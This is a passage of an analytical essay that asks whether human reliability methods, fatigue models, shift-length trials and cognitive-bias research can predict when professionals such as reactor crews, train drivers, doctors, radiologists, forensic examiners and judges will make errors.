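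The little evidence on whether IDHEAS estimates error probabilities accurately is discouraging. Ujita, in *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, reports a comparison of THERP, the EPRI method and IDHEAS on one failure event from each of Japan's two main reactor types. The three methods gave different human error probabilities for both events. Two cases are too few to show that IDHEAS is inaccurate, and the methods were compared with one another rather than with crews' performance, so IDHEAS could have been the closest to the truth. A blind test of the kind done at Halden, with crews whose results had not shaped the method, would show whether it is, but such a test is hard to find.

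The other response was to collect more data. SACADA is an NRC database in which instructors record how crews perform in their regular simulator training and the conditions they faced. Rare errors take many attempts to measure. Between 2006 and 2018, the Halden project ran about 60 crews through more than 250 simulations. If crews fail a certain task once in 1,000 times, there is a 78% chance that 250 attempts would include no failures. Observing ten failures would take about 10,000 attempts.

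Crews train constantly, so training can supply far more attempts than any experiment. But crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, unlike real crews on a quiet night, and they train only on accidents that somebody has thought of. Bye doubted that anyone could estimate HEPs directly from the data, without HRA methods. He and his colleagues had earlier concluded that this would take an enormous number of scenarios. SACADA may be more useful for checking the nominal values and multipliers in existing methods, but analysts can't independently test a method with records already used to adjust it.

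### Does the exact figure matter?

Practitioners can reasonably reply that the relative sizes of the estimates matter more than their exact values. The NRC describes consistency between human error probabilities as one of the fundamental goals of human reliability analysis, meaning that harder tasks should get higher figures. Outside reviewers of a risk assessment can't check every probability in detail, so they also concentrate on the relative values. The analysis is meant to make the plant safer, and for that an engineer needs to know what makes a task dangerous more than she needs a precise probability.

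HEART's advice on which remedy is best doesn't depend on the accuracy of the nominal HEP. In the earlier example, removing the need to unlearn a technique would cut the HEP from 0.11 to 0.018. Correcting the operator's view of the risk would cut it to 0.032, and more experience to 0.061. If the nominal HEP of 0.003 is wrong by a factor of ten, all of these figures are wrong by the same factor, but removing the need to unlearn the technique is still the best remedy.

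The proportions, however, can change which remedy is best. If the analyst had judged that only 0.3 of the effect of unlearning applied, its multiplier would be 2.5 instead of 6, and correcting the operator's view of the risk would become the best remedy. In a similar case from the American study, one team using ASEP ranked the events reasonably but misjudged why one task was hard. The crew had to understand what was happening, yet the team attributed most of the HEP to the chance of carrying out the actions wrongly. A plant that relied on that analysis would have tried to improve how the crew carried out the actions instead of how it understood the situation.

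The reply also depends on the rankings being good, and at Halden they often weren't. They were better in the American study, but the four events there ranged from one that every crew failed to a textbook accident, and an experienced operator could probably have ranked them without any method. The practitioners' case is strongest for the descriptions of how crews get into trouble. Knowing that a crew will be in trouble if the radiation alarms fail is useful whatever the probability, and a plant can change its procedures or training in response.

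But some decisions need the figure itself. A regulator has to compare the crew with the equipment, and an employer might want to compare the crew with an AI system whose error rate it has measured. In the example of the broken pipe, the crew and the pump each failed once in 1,000 times, so each contributed half the risk. If the crew's HEP is wrong by a factor of ten, their true share could be as low as 9% or as high as 91%. The plant's owner could then buy a better pump when it needed a better procedure, or the reverse, because of an estimate that would have counted as precise in Kirwan's test.

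## Can fatigue and workload research say when people will fail?

Human reliability analysts usually weigh fatigue by judgement, as one of the factors that shape performance. Sleep researchers have a more exact method. Their biomathematical models use a planned work schedule to predict alertness for every minute of a shift, and airlines, armed forces and railways use them to plan rosters. This research seems the most likely to tell employers when their staff will make errors.

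### From a roster to a score

The models build on the two-process model of sleep, which the Swiss researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. The first process is sleep pressure, which rises while we are awake and falls while we sleep. The second is the body clock, a rhythm of about 24 hours that makes us least alert in the early hours of the morning, even if we slept well during the day.

In a widely used version of the model, sleep pressure S runs from 0 to 1. If it starts at S₀, its value t hours later is

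awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

asleep: S = S₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

A hypothetical train driver normally sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00. Her sleep pressure is 0.09 when she wakes and 0.62 when she goes to bed. One day she works from 22:00 to 06:00. By 07:00 she has been awake for 24 hours and the pressure is 0.76. Five hours' sleep lowers it to 0.23, so she starts her second day with more than twice the usual pressure. Her body clock has also barely adjusted to working at night.

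The Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness model (SAFTE), originally developed for the US Army and Air Force, combines the same two influences. It produces an "effectiveness" score from 0 to 100 that tracks how fast people respond in a simple reaction-time test. *Validation and Calibration of a Fatigue Assessment Tool for Railroad Work Schedules* (Hursh, Raslear and colleagues, 2008) describes how a scheduling program called FAST applies the model to railway crews.

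A roster shows when the driver worked but not when she slept, so the program has to estimate her sleep. It assumes a bedtime of 22:00, at most eight hours' sleep a day, and generally no sleep between noon and 20:00. These rules draw on a study of railway engineers' diaries. If the railway calls the driver at 20:00 for her first night shift, the program assumes she didn't nap that afternoon.

| Time | Hours awake | Score | Lapses of attention, compared with a rested person by day | Blood alcohol level with a similar effect |
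|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:00 | 16 | 90 | 1.5 times | |
| 01:00 | 18 | 80 | 3 times | |
| 01:30 | 18.5 | 77 | 4 times | 0.05% |
| 04:00 | 21 | 70 | 5 times | 0.08% |
| 05:00 | 22 | 69 | 5.4 times | |

The score drops ten points between 23:00 and 01:00 but only one point between 04:00 and 05:00. If she stayed awake after the shift, it would not reach 60 until just before the next midnight, after nearly 41 hours without sleep, because the daytime rise of the body clock offsets much of the growing sleep pressure. A two-hour nap at 20:00 before the shift would have improved her performance at 04:00 by 4–6%. Repeated short sleep lowers performance more than one late night. After a week of four hours' sleep a day, the score is 48 at 04:00 and only 72 at 16:00.

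These figures describe an average person who slept when the program assumed she did. The program assumes the driver goes to bed after her first night shift and sleeps until noon. If her children wake her at nine, her score stays the same because the roster hasn't changed.

### Fourteen hundred railway accidents

Hursh and colleagues tested the model on accidents at five large American freight railways between 2003 and mid-2005. They collected the crews' work histories for the 30 days before each of about 1,400 accidents. The railways had attributed about 400 of these to human factors, such as running past a stop signal, and about 1,000 to track or equipment. If the score measures fatigue, low scores should go with more human-factors accidents but not with more track or equipment accidents.

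The researchers calculated an effectiveness score for each of the more than one million half-hours in the work histories, then compared the share of accidents at each level of effectiveness with the share of working time. For example, crews spent 2.7% of their working time at scores of 50 or below, but 4.5% of the crew members in human-factors accidents had such scores when the accident happened. The ratio is 1.65, so the risk was 65% higher than if accidents were unrelated to the score. The table leaves out the few people who regularly worked nights, whom the researchers analysed separately.

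| Score | Share of working time | Relative risk of a human-factors accident | Relative risk of other accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 42.0% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 80–90 | 23.4% | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| 70–80 | 15.8% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 60–70 | 11.8% | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| 50–60 | 4.3% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50 or below | 2.7% | 1.65 | 0.85 |

The human-factors column rises fairly steadily as the score falls, with a correlation of −0.93, compared with only −0.14 for other accidents. On this basis, Hursh and colleagues declared the model valid. Steven Hursh led both the model's development and the study.

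The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because it comes from six points. Accidents caused by broken rails and faulty equipment also became more common as scores fell to 50, and at scores between 60 and 70 they increased more than human-factors accidents did. Perhaps both kinds of accident are likelier at night for reasons unrelated to the crew's alertness. Hursh and colleagues say that human-factors risk clearly exceeds the risk of other accidents below a score of 70, but they compared it with the average risk of other accidents at all scores. In their appendix, at scores of 70 or below, human-factors accidents were 21% above chance and other accidents were 24.5% above it.

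The two kinds of accident differ only in the bottom row, which has 33 crew members, about 13 more than chance would give. Most trains have a crew of two, so those 33 people were in roughly 17 accidents. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for this risk, with night workers included, is 1.10 to 2.10, but it treats the two people in a cab as separate cases. If they always had the same score, the interval would be about 0.9 to 2.3, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

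The scores are also of little use for predicting when an accident will happen. Using them to rank half-hours of work by risk would give an AUC of about 0.54, based on the published counts, which is barely better than guessing. A warning at every score of 70 or below would cover 19% of working time and catch 23% of the crew members who had human-factors accidents.

Even perfect rosters might not prevent many accidents. If the railways had kept every crew's score above 90 at all times, human-factors accidents would have fallen by 16%, assuming fatigue caused the whole pattern. But other accidents were also 15% below average at those scores, and rested drivers don't prevent problems such as broken rails, so fatigue may explain little of the 16%.

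The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which sponsored the study, then tried the same test on a rival model used by two large railways, the Fatigue Audit InterDyne (FAID). Tabak and Raslear (2010), in *Procedures for Validation and Calibration of Human Fatigue Models*, found that FAID's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human-factors risk and 0.77 with the risk of other accidents. With six data points, a correlation must exceed 0.811 to be statistically significant. Because only the first correlation was significant, Tabak and Raslear declared FAID valid, though the risk of other accidents rose more steeply with the score. No FAID score marked a significant increase in human-factors risk, so they took FAID's danger threshold from the SAFTE scores instead.

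The two models give consistent results on average but often conflicting ones for particular hours of work. When the SAFTE score was between 70 and 80, FAID scores averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 20, so the same hour could count as rested under one model and exhausted under the other. Tabak and Raslear concluded that the link between the two scores had no practical value for individuals.

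### People who cope and people who don't

Prediction is hard partly because people respond very differently to lost sleep. In 2004 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues kept 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions and tested them throughout. Some people's performance collapsed while others' hardly changed, and largely the same people did badly each time. These stable differences accounted for about two-thirds to nine-tenths of the variance in impairment, depending on the test. The people who felt sleepiest were not necessarily those who performed worst.

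Because this trait is stable, it could in principle be measured and used for prediction. An employer could keep every driver awake for 36 hours to find out who shouldn't work nights, but few drivers would agree to it. Fatigue models start from averages. According to *Applications of Biomathematical Fatigue Models*, 2025 guidance from the airlines' trade association IATA, many of them are based on data from small numbers of university students or military personnel.

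Researchers have tried to adjust fatigue models to individuals using data from ordinary work. In *The Next Generation of Fatigue Prediction Models*, Wilson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) tested whether this is feasible. They chose values for the parameters of a fatigue model, simulated test results using the sleep and testing times of 64 submariners, and then tried to recover the values from those results. They could recover the strength and timing of the body clock, but their estimates of how fast fatigue builds up while awake and wears off during sleep were very uncertain, even though they pooled all 64 people and assumed the model was exactly right. Estimates from one person's data would be worse.

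Most models also leave out how hard people work. A controller who handles 40 aircraft and one who handles four get the same score if they slept at the same times. Wilson and colleagues show how to add workload to the equations, but the researcher has to assume how work and lost sleep combine, and there are few data to check the assumption. In their example, hard work adds fatigue only when the worker is short of sleep. Their version also doesn't explain why very quiet work can be tiring.

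Rail workers often get several short nights of sleep in a row. Sherry and Philbrick (2017), in *Modelling the effectiveness of fatigue countermeasures in rail operations*, found that none of the fatigue models they compared predicted the effects of such restricted sleep very well.

IATA also objects that accidents and injuries, corrected for the number of people at work, peak at about midnight, whereas sleepiness peaks between 03:00 and 05:00. The railway accidents roughly fit this pattern, since those involving human factors were most common between midnight and 03:00. IATA's other objection is that the models count only the short-term effects of a schedule. Years of rotating shifts also seem to raise the risk of injury, and IATA thinks this accounts for most of the extra risk of abnormal hours. If so, a good score for next week's roster may be falsely reassuring for somebody who has worked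 nights for a decade.

IATA nevertheless recommends the models for comparing schedules, for instance to choose the departure time and layover of a very long flight. An airline can reasonably conclude that one roster is more tiring than another without knowing how many errors either will cause. But IATA warns against using a score as a "green light" or as the only basis for a decision, and says that an airline must check any upper limit on scores against its own operations. Tabak and Raslear cite a similar warning in a safety alert from the transport regulator in New South Wales, that a FAID score below 80 doesn't necessarily mean a worker isn't fatigued. US rules nonetheless give the models an official role. A railway that wants to use a new model for its required analysis of schedules must first send the FRA evidence of its validity, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

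### Shorter shifts in hospitals

Accident records can show only a correlation between schedules and errors. Hospitals have run a better test with doctors in training, by changing their schedules and counting their errors. In the United States these doctors, called residents (or interns in their first year), have traditionally worked shifts of 24 hours or more.

The first trial seemed to settle the matter. In 2004 Christopher Landrigan and colleagues published a comparison of two schedules in intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Interns worked either the traditional schedule or one without the long shifts, and physicians observed them directly. On the traditional schedule they made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 100.1 on the new one, which is 36% more. According to *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession*, a later review,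 they also slept 5.8 hours less a week and made about six times as many serious diagnostic errors. (An article from the hospital, Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, describes the result as 36% fewer errors on the new schedule, but the rates give 26% fewer.)

The trial was too small to show whether patients came to more harm. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* reports a larger study, in which 2,737 interns across the country filled in monthly surveys. The odds that an intern reported a significant error due to fatigue were 3.5 times as high in months with one to four long shifts as in months with none, and 7.5 times as high in months with five or more. But the interns themselves decided which errors were due to fatigue, and an intern who has just worked 30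 hours is more likely to blame tiredness than one who is well rested.

In 2011 the body that accredits American residency programmes limited interns to 16 hours at a stretch. In two large trials, researchers then randomly assigned whole training programmes to the standard rules or to flexible rules that allowed longer shifts but kept the 80-hour limit on the working week.

The FIRST trial, which Karl Bilimoria and colleagues published in 2016, covered 117 surgical programmes and 138,691 patients. Death or a serious complication followed 9.1% of operations under the flexible rules and 9.0% under the standard ones. iCOMPARE made the same comparison in 63 internal medicine programmes. In its 2019 results, 30-day mortality went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The researchers concluded that flexibility was no worse, meaning it was unlikely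 to raise mortality by a full percentage point more than the standard rules did. The data were still compatible with an excess of 0.9 points under the flexible rules, or nine more deaths per 1,000 patients.

Neither trial counted errors, and patients survive many errors. The rules may also have changed doctors' lives less than supporters and critics assumed. Interns in iCOMPARE slept an average of 6.85 hours a day under the flexible rules and 7.03 under the standard ones, a difference of 11 minutes. The trials are therefore better evidence about the rules than about fatigue.

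*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports the ROSTERS trial, which also counted errors, in six paediatric intensive care units. Each unit used two resident schedules in random order, one that included shifts of 24 hours or more and one with day and night shifts of 16 hours or less. The researchers expected fewer errors on the shorter shifts.

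Residents made more serious errors on the shorter shifts, at 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0 on the long ones, an increase of 53% after statistical adjustment. The rate for everyone in the units was also higher, at 181.3 compared with 131.5. Yet JournalFeed's *ICU Resident Shift Length and Effect on Patient Safety*, a summary for doctors, notes that residents on the shorter shifts slept longer and performed better on tests of alertness, as sleep research would predict. A biomathematical model would presumably have rated the shorter shifts better too.

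Errors rose on the shorter shifts at three hospitals, stayed about the same at two and fell at one. Workload is the most likely explanation. Residents averaged 6.7 patients each on the long shifts and 8.8 on the short ones, because the hospitals had to cover more shifts without enough extra doctors. The 2004 trial had kept workload constant. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital, residents at one site started with four or five patients each and those at another with ten, and the units with the highest workloads before the trial fared worst.

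When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per resident, the shorter shifts no longer went with more errors. This shows only that the shorter shifts were no worse, not that they are safer when hospitals hire enough staff. The researchers also didn't assign the number of patients at random, so units with many patients per resident may differ in other ways. The extra patients were a consequence of the new schedule, so a hospital that adopts it without more staff should expect more errors, as in the unadjusted result.

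Shorter shifts also mean that doctors hand over patients more often, which could have contributed because information can be lost at each handover. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, a 2023 review, found insufficient evidence to conclude that limits on working hours make patients safer.

The trials are compatible with the claim that tired doctors make more errors. But ROSTERS shows that being right about this isn't enough to predict whether a new roster will raise or lower the number of errors. Its researchers included some of the leading experts on doctors' fatigue, and they predicted the wrong direction.

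### Watching for something rare

Errors of attention can increase within a single shift, even among people who have slept well. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch for submarines before they began to miss them. Norman Mackworth had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report whenever it took a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

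Mackworth's result lets employers forecast when performance will decline, so they can change the watch after half an hour. But professional work seldom resembles watching a blank dial. The English breast-screening study mentioned in the first section found no such decline, and the readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms as they went on.

An earlier trial in the same screening programme, published by Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues in 2016, tested a remedy for the decline. Two readers examine each mammogram, usually in the same order, so if both tire, they will be at their worst on the same women. In the trial, the second reader went through the batch in reverse order for half of about 1.2 million women. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of these women and 0.87% of the others, which is no meaningful difference.

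At work, how rare targets are seems to matter more than how long people spend looking for them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects, a task similar to screening X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When 10% did, they missed 16%, and when 1% did, they missed 30%.

This effect, unlike the decline over a watch, also appeared among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When some of them read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, the higher miss rate means about one more missed cancer for every 1,100 women screened.

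People who rarely see a target give up the search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell images with a target from images without one need not change. The AUC, which measures this ability, can therefore stay the same while misses quadruple, so it is not enough on its own to judge the risk. This may explain why a 2003 laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues found no significant change in radiologists' AUC when the share of abnormal images varied between 2% and 28%.

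A hospital can estimate how rare cancer will be among the women it screens, so it can foresee that radiologists will miss more cancers in screening than on a test set. It can't assume that its own miss rate will match the 30% from another hospital, because the rate depends on the images and on how the radiologists weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm. One possible remedy doesn't require anyone to try harder. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again.

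### Which errors the research can foresee

The evidence is strongest about the conditions in which people fail, but there is also some evidence about the kinds of error they make. Lack of sleep makes people slow and inattentive, so we should expect them to miss more signals. Hursh and colleagues looked for this in the accident reports. Crew members with scores of 70 or below accounted for 12 of the 31 cases (39%) in which a crew failed to comply with a stop signal, compared with 24% of all the human-factors causes recorded. This is consistent with the expected effect, but the researchers had picked out the ten causes that were most over-represented at low scores, and a few causes would look over-represented by chance.

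The research is worse at predicting how often people will fail. In the laboratory, lapses are five times as likely at a score of 70 as in a rested person, yet human-factors accidents at scores of 70 or below were only 21% more common than chance. The models leave out the alarms, colleagues and luck that keep most lapses from becoming accidents. Prediction is harder still in hospitals, because the remedy for fatigue can change the workload, as it did in ROSTERS.

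An employer can't learn from a roster which person will fail, and would have to test people individually. Hursh and colleagues estimate that the probability of a given railway worker having a human-factors accident on a particular shift has four or five zeros after the decimal point. If it is one in 100,000, a score of 50 or below raises it to about one in 60,000. That increase may justify a different roster for a thousand drivers, but it doesn't show which of them will miss a signal tonight.

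## Do known cognitive biases predict professionals' mistakes?

An employer can learn from a fatigue score that a driver is more likely to make a mistake, but not what the mistake will be. Research on cognitive biases could predict more, because a bias pushes errors in a particular direction. If judges lean towards the first number they hear, for example, a lawyer who knows that number should be able to predict whether a sentence will be too long or too short.

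The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began research on cognitive biases in the 1970s. They proposed that people simplify hard judgements with mental shortcuts, called heuristics, which often work but lead to systematic errors, or biases. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* (Berthet, 2022), a review of management, finance, medicine and law, cites a textbook that lists 53 of these biases.

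### How a laboratory finds a bias

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement too close to the first piece of information received. In a well-known experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, participants watched a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 that the experimenters had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

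Researchers can detect this bias without knowing the right answer. The wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so only the number it showed can explain the 20-point gap in answers. Dividing that gap by the 55 points between the two anchors gives an anchoring index of 0.36. An index of 0 would mean that people ignored the wheel, and an index of 1 would mean that their answers moved as far as the anchors did.

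This result is a difference between two groups, so we can't tell which participants the wheel influenced or whether it made their answers worse. Someone who would otherwise have guessed far too high came closer to the truth after seeing a 10. A bias predicts a shift in people's answers, but whether that shift causes an error depends on what they would have answered otherwise.

Base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is, leads to plainly wrong answers. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that comes out positive in 5% of people who don't have it. They asked how likely it is that someone with a positive result has the disease. Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 others also test positive, so the chance is about one in 51, or 2%. The most common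 answer, given by 27 of the 60, was 95%, and only 11 answered correctly.

### From the laboratory to the job

A cognitive bias can predict a professional's error only if the laboratory effect replicates, experts show it too, it appears in their real work, and someone knows its direction and size in the case at hand.

The classic biases have replicated well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues retested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. All four anchoring questions produced the effect, and it was larger than in the original study. But anchoring can fail when people see a number without having to consider it. In a 2018 project by the same network, a number in a product's name had almost no effect on people's sales forecasts. The framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains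 or as losses, replicated in the 2014 study at about half its original size. Base-rate neglect has also persisted. When Manrai and colleagues put the Harvard question to 61 medical staff and students in Boston in 2014, 95% was again the most common answer, with 27 people giving it and 14 answering correctly.

Anchoring affects experts too. Berthet describes an experiment in which criminal trial judges read about the same crime and a prosecutor's demand of either 34 or 12 months in prison. Their average sentences were 24.4 and 17.6 months, respectively. (The review gives the difference as eight months, but these averages are less than seven months apart.) The anchoring index is 0.31, close to the 0.36 from the wheel experiment, and experienced judges were no less affected. A prosecutor's demand might contain useful information, but the same researchers found anchoring even when a throw of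 dice determined the demand.

The evidence on the third condition is thinner. Most of it comes from vignettes, which are short written cases. For example, *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* draws on five experiments in which 265 junior doctors were given cases that were rarely longer than 300 words. Berthet reports that 77% of the 213 studies in one systematic review of medical decisions used hypothetical vignettes. The review found a bias in 68% of the studies, but only 34% of the studies were of medical personnel, so the 68% figure is weak evidence about doctors.

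Hypothetical cases can overstate or understate bias. In a 1975 study, judges setting bail for fictitious defendants considered relevant facts such as the criminal record, but in real cases they followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. The recommendation may have been a far stronger anchor than any in the laboratory, or prosecutors may already have taken the record into account.

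Finance has better data because researchers can study actual trades, but the trades Berthet reviews are mostly by private investors. The best evidence on professionals comes from finance executives, who forecast the stock market's return over the next year in 40 quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2011. They gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, but only 36% of the ranges did. One can safely predict that such a range is too narrow, but not whether the market will end up above or below it.

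It is hard to predict how common a bias will be. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 studies of physicians. According to Berthet, the prevalence of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8% in the three most comprehensive studies. A bias can also disappear when people change how they work. Senior bank managers showed a framing effect when they chose directly between two strategies, but not when they first drew a map of causes and effects.

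The direction of an error can also be uncertain, because biases can conflict. Base-rate neglect should make doctors overdiagnose rare diseases, but radiologists in the screening study described in the previous section missed a larger share of cancers when cancer was rare.

### A label in the emergency department

One of the largest field studies of anchoring among doctors covers patients with heart failure who come to an emergency department short of breath. The cause may be their heart failure or something else, such as a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill. Before the doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse records a reason for the visit. Some nurses write only "shortness of breath", and others add "CHF", for congestive heart failure.

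*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) compared the two groups across 108,019 visits to 104 American veterans' hospitals and clinics between 2011 and 2018. The study adjusted for age, severity of heart failure, several risk factors for embolism and other differences, and in effect compared patients of the same doctor.

| | Label mentioned heart failure | Label did not |
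|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Minutes from arrival to that test | 90.4 | 74.9 |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row shows that embolisms turned up about equally often in both groups within a month. The label therefore didn't mark patients with a lower risk of embolism, which would have justified testing fewer of them, and the lower rate of testing probably delayed some diagnoses.

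The nurses didn't assign the labels at random. They may have known something that the records don't show, or the patients may have told both nurse and doctor that their heart trouble was back, in which case the doctor was responding to the patient and not the label. Ly and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. The label also differs from the wheel in the laboratory. According to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, a defining feature of anchoring is that even an irrelevant number can cause it. A patient's heart failure is relevant, so a doctor should give it some weight, and the bias is giving it too much.

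Giving every patient with the label a second look would catch few more undiagnosed embolisms than checking the same number of visits at random. On the adjusted rates, about 1.1% of labelled patients had an embolism that the emergency department didn't diagnose, compared with 0.9% of the others. A warning rule based on the label would flag about 4,400 visits and catch about 50 of some 950 such patients, or 5%, compared with 4% for random checks. The label itself seems to account for only about seven late diagnoses in eight years, and Ly and colleagues agree that its contribution is probably small. But their proposed remedy, showing doctors the patient's symptoms first instead of a diagnosis, is cheap and doesn't require predicting anything about individual patients.

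### The eightieth birthday

Left-digit bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a number's first digit, is the reason shops charge $4.99. It might also lead a doctor to think of a 79-year-old patient as in his seventies and of one who has just turned 80 as much older. *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) examined patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, who were admitted to hospital with a heart attack within two weeks of their 80th birthday. Surgeons performed a bypass on 7.0% of those admitted before the birthday and 5.3% of those admitted after it. Clinical guidelines don't recommend fewer bypasses from the age of 80, and there was no such drop at the 77th to 79th or 81st to 83rd birthdays.

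The comparison with the 79th and 81st birthdays makes the study convincing, because if birthdays in general had changed who got surgery, the effect should have shown up there too. However, the group just after the 80th birthday had 5,036 patients and the group just before it only 4,426. Chance alone would hardly ever produce such a large gap, so the two groups may differ in some way, although their recorded characteristics were similar.

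Patients admitted after the birthday were also more likely to die within 30 days (19.8% against 17.7%). The drop in surgery can't explain all of this 2.1-point difference. It affected about 1.7 patients in 100, so it would account for only about 1.7 points even if all of those patients died for lack of surgery. Doctors may also have treated patients over 80 more cautiously in other ways, or the true difference may be smaller, since its confidence interval extends down to 0.5 points.

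This bias meets the conditions for prediction better than most, since we know where it occurs, which way it shifts decisions, and roughly how much. But about 98 of every 100 patients would have received the same decision on surgery on either side of their 80th birthday, and nobody can identify the other two. The study shows that surgeons treated similar patients differently, but not whether they operated too rarely at 80 or too often at 79, so it also isn't clear who got the wrong treatment.

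The bias toward the first digit of a patient's age may not carry over to other doctors. Shurtz (2022), in *Heuristic thinking in the workplace*, found no sign of it among Israeli primary care doctors in ordinary visits with clear information about the patient. When they saw unfamiliar patients who wanted immediate care, they were more likely to order basic tests for those just past a birthday ending in zero. Doctors seem more likely to rely on the first digit when they have little information and little time.

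### What the examiner knows about the case

Forensic examiners offer a cleaner test, because researchers can change the context while keeping the evidence the same. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron had five fingerprint experts each re-examine a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in real casework about five years earlier. A colleague told each expert that the pair was the one from which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three said the prints didn't match, one said there was too little information to decide, and only one stood by the match.

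The experts didn't know that they were in a study, so the conditions were close to those of their ordinary work. But there were only five of them, and nobody re-examined a pair without hearing the story. In a follow-up, six experts judged eight pairs each. Only two were consistent with all their own past decisions, and some of the reversals were on pairs presented without a misleading story.

In a larger study by Ulery and colleagues (2012), 72 examiners saw the same prints again after some months and repeated about 90% of their decisions. If each of Dror's five experts had had the same 10% chance of reversing a decision, the probability of four or more reversals would be about one in 2,000. Unless the prints were unusually difficult, the story must have had an effect.

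Dror and Greg Hampikian found a similar effect in DNA analysis in 2011. In a rape case in the US state of Georgia, analysts who knew that another suspect had testified against a man concluded that he could not be ruled out as a source of the DNA in a mixed sample. Of 17 examiners who saw the same data without the background, one agreed, four called it inconclusive and 12 ruled him out.

The direction of contextual bias is perhaps the easiest to predict. If an examiner knows that the police have a confession, any error is likely to favour the police's theory. To guard against this, the laboratory can keep the confession from her until she has finished. These small studies of deliberately chosen cases can't show how often context changes a verdict in ordinary casework.

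### The parole judges

Probably the most famous claim about bias in professionals is that judges are harsher before lunch. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, that eight Israeli judges made on parole boards over 50 days. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day and after each of two meal breaks, but almost none by the end of each session. The researchers suggested that making one decision after another wears judges out, so they fall back on refusing, the easy default.

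If this is right, a prisoner's place in the queue predicted the ruling better than the severity of his crime, which had no consistent effect. The researchers argued that his place was a matter of luck, because it depended mostly on when his lawyer arrived, and the judge chose when to take the break without knowing the details of the next case.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) disputed this in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They obtained 227 further decisions and interviewed people who worked in the system, including three lawyers and a parole judge. According to Glöckner's *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016), they concluded that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted after they accounted for lawyers but, as Glöckner points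 out, didn't say whether it was as steep.

Glöckner also showed that a decline could appear even if every ruling was perfectly fair. Granting a request took 7.4 minutes on average and refusing one took 5.2. Suppose a judge avoids starting a case that looks likely to run into the break. With five minutes left, 46% of the cases that will end in refusal are short enough to fit, but only 12% of those that will end in release. Judges granted about 36% of requests overall, so the share of releases among the cases that fit is

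0.36 × 0.12 ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13

The late slots therefore fill with refusals, and the longer cases wait until after the meal. A simulated judge who made no errors and worked this way produced a decline much like the one in the data.

This explanation works only if the judge or someone on the staff can roughly estimate how long the next case will take. When Glöckner removed that ability from the simulation, the decline disappeared. A downward slope returned when he let each ruling resemble the one before it and dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study had done. He also found the size of the effect suspicious. When 23 laboratories jointly tested mental depletion, the proposed cause, they found an effect close to zero.

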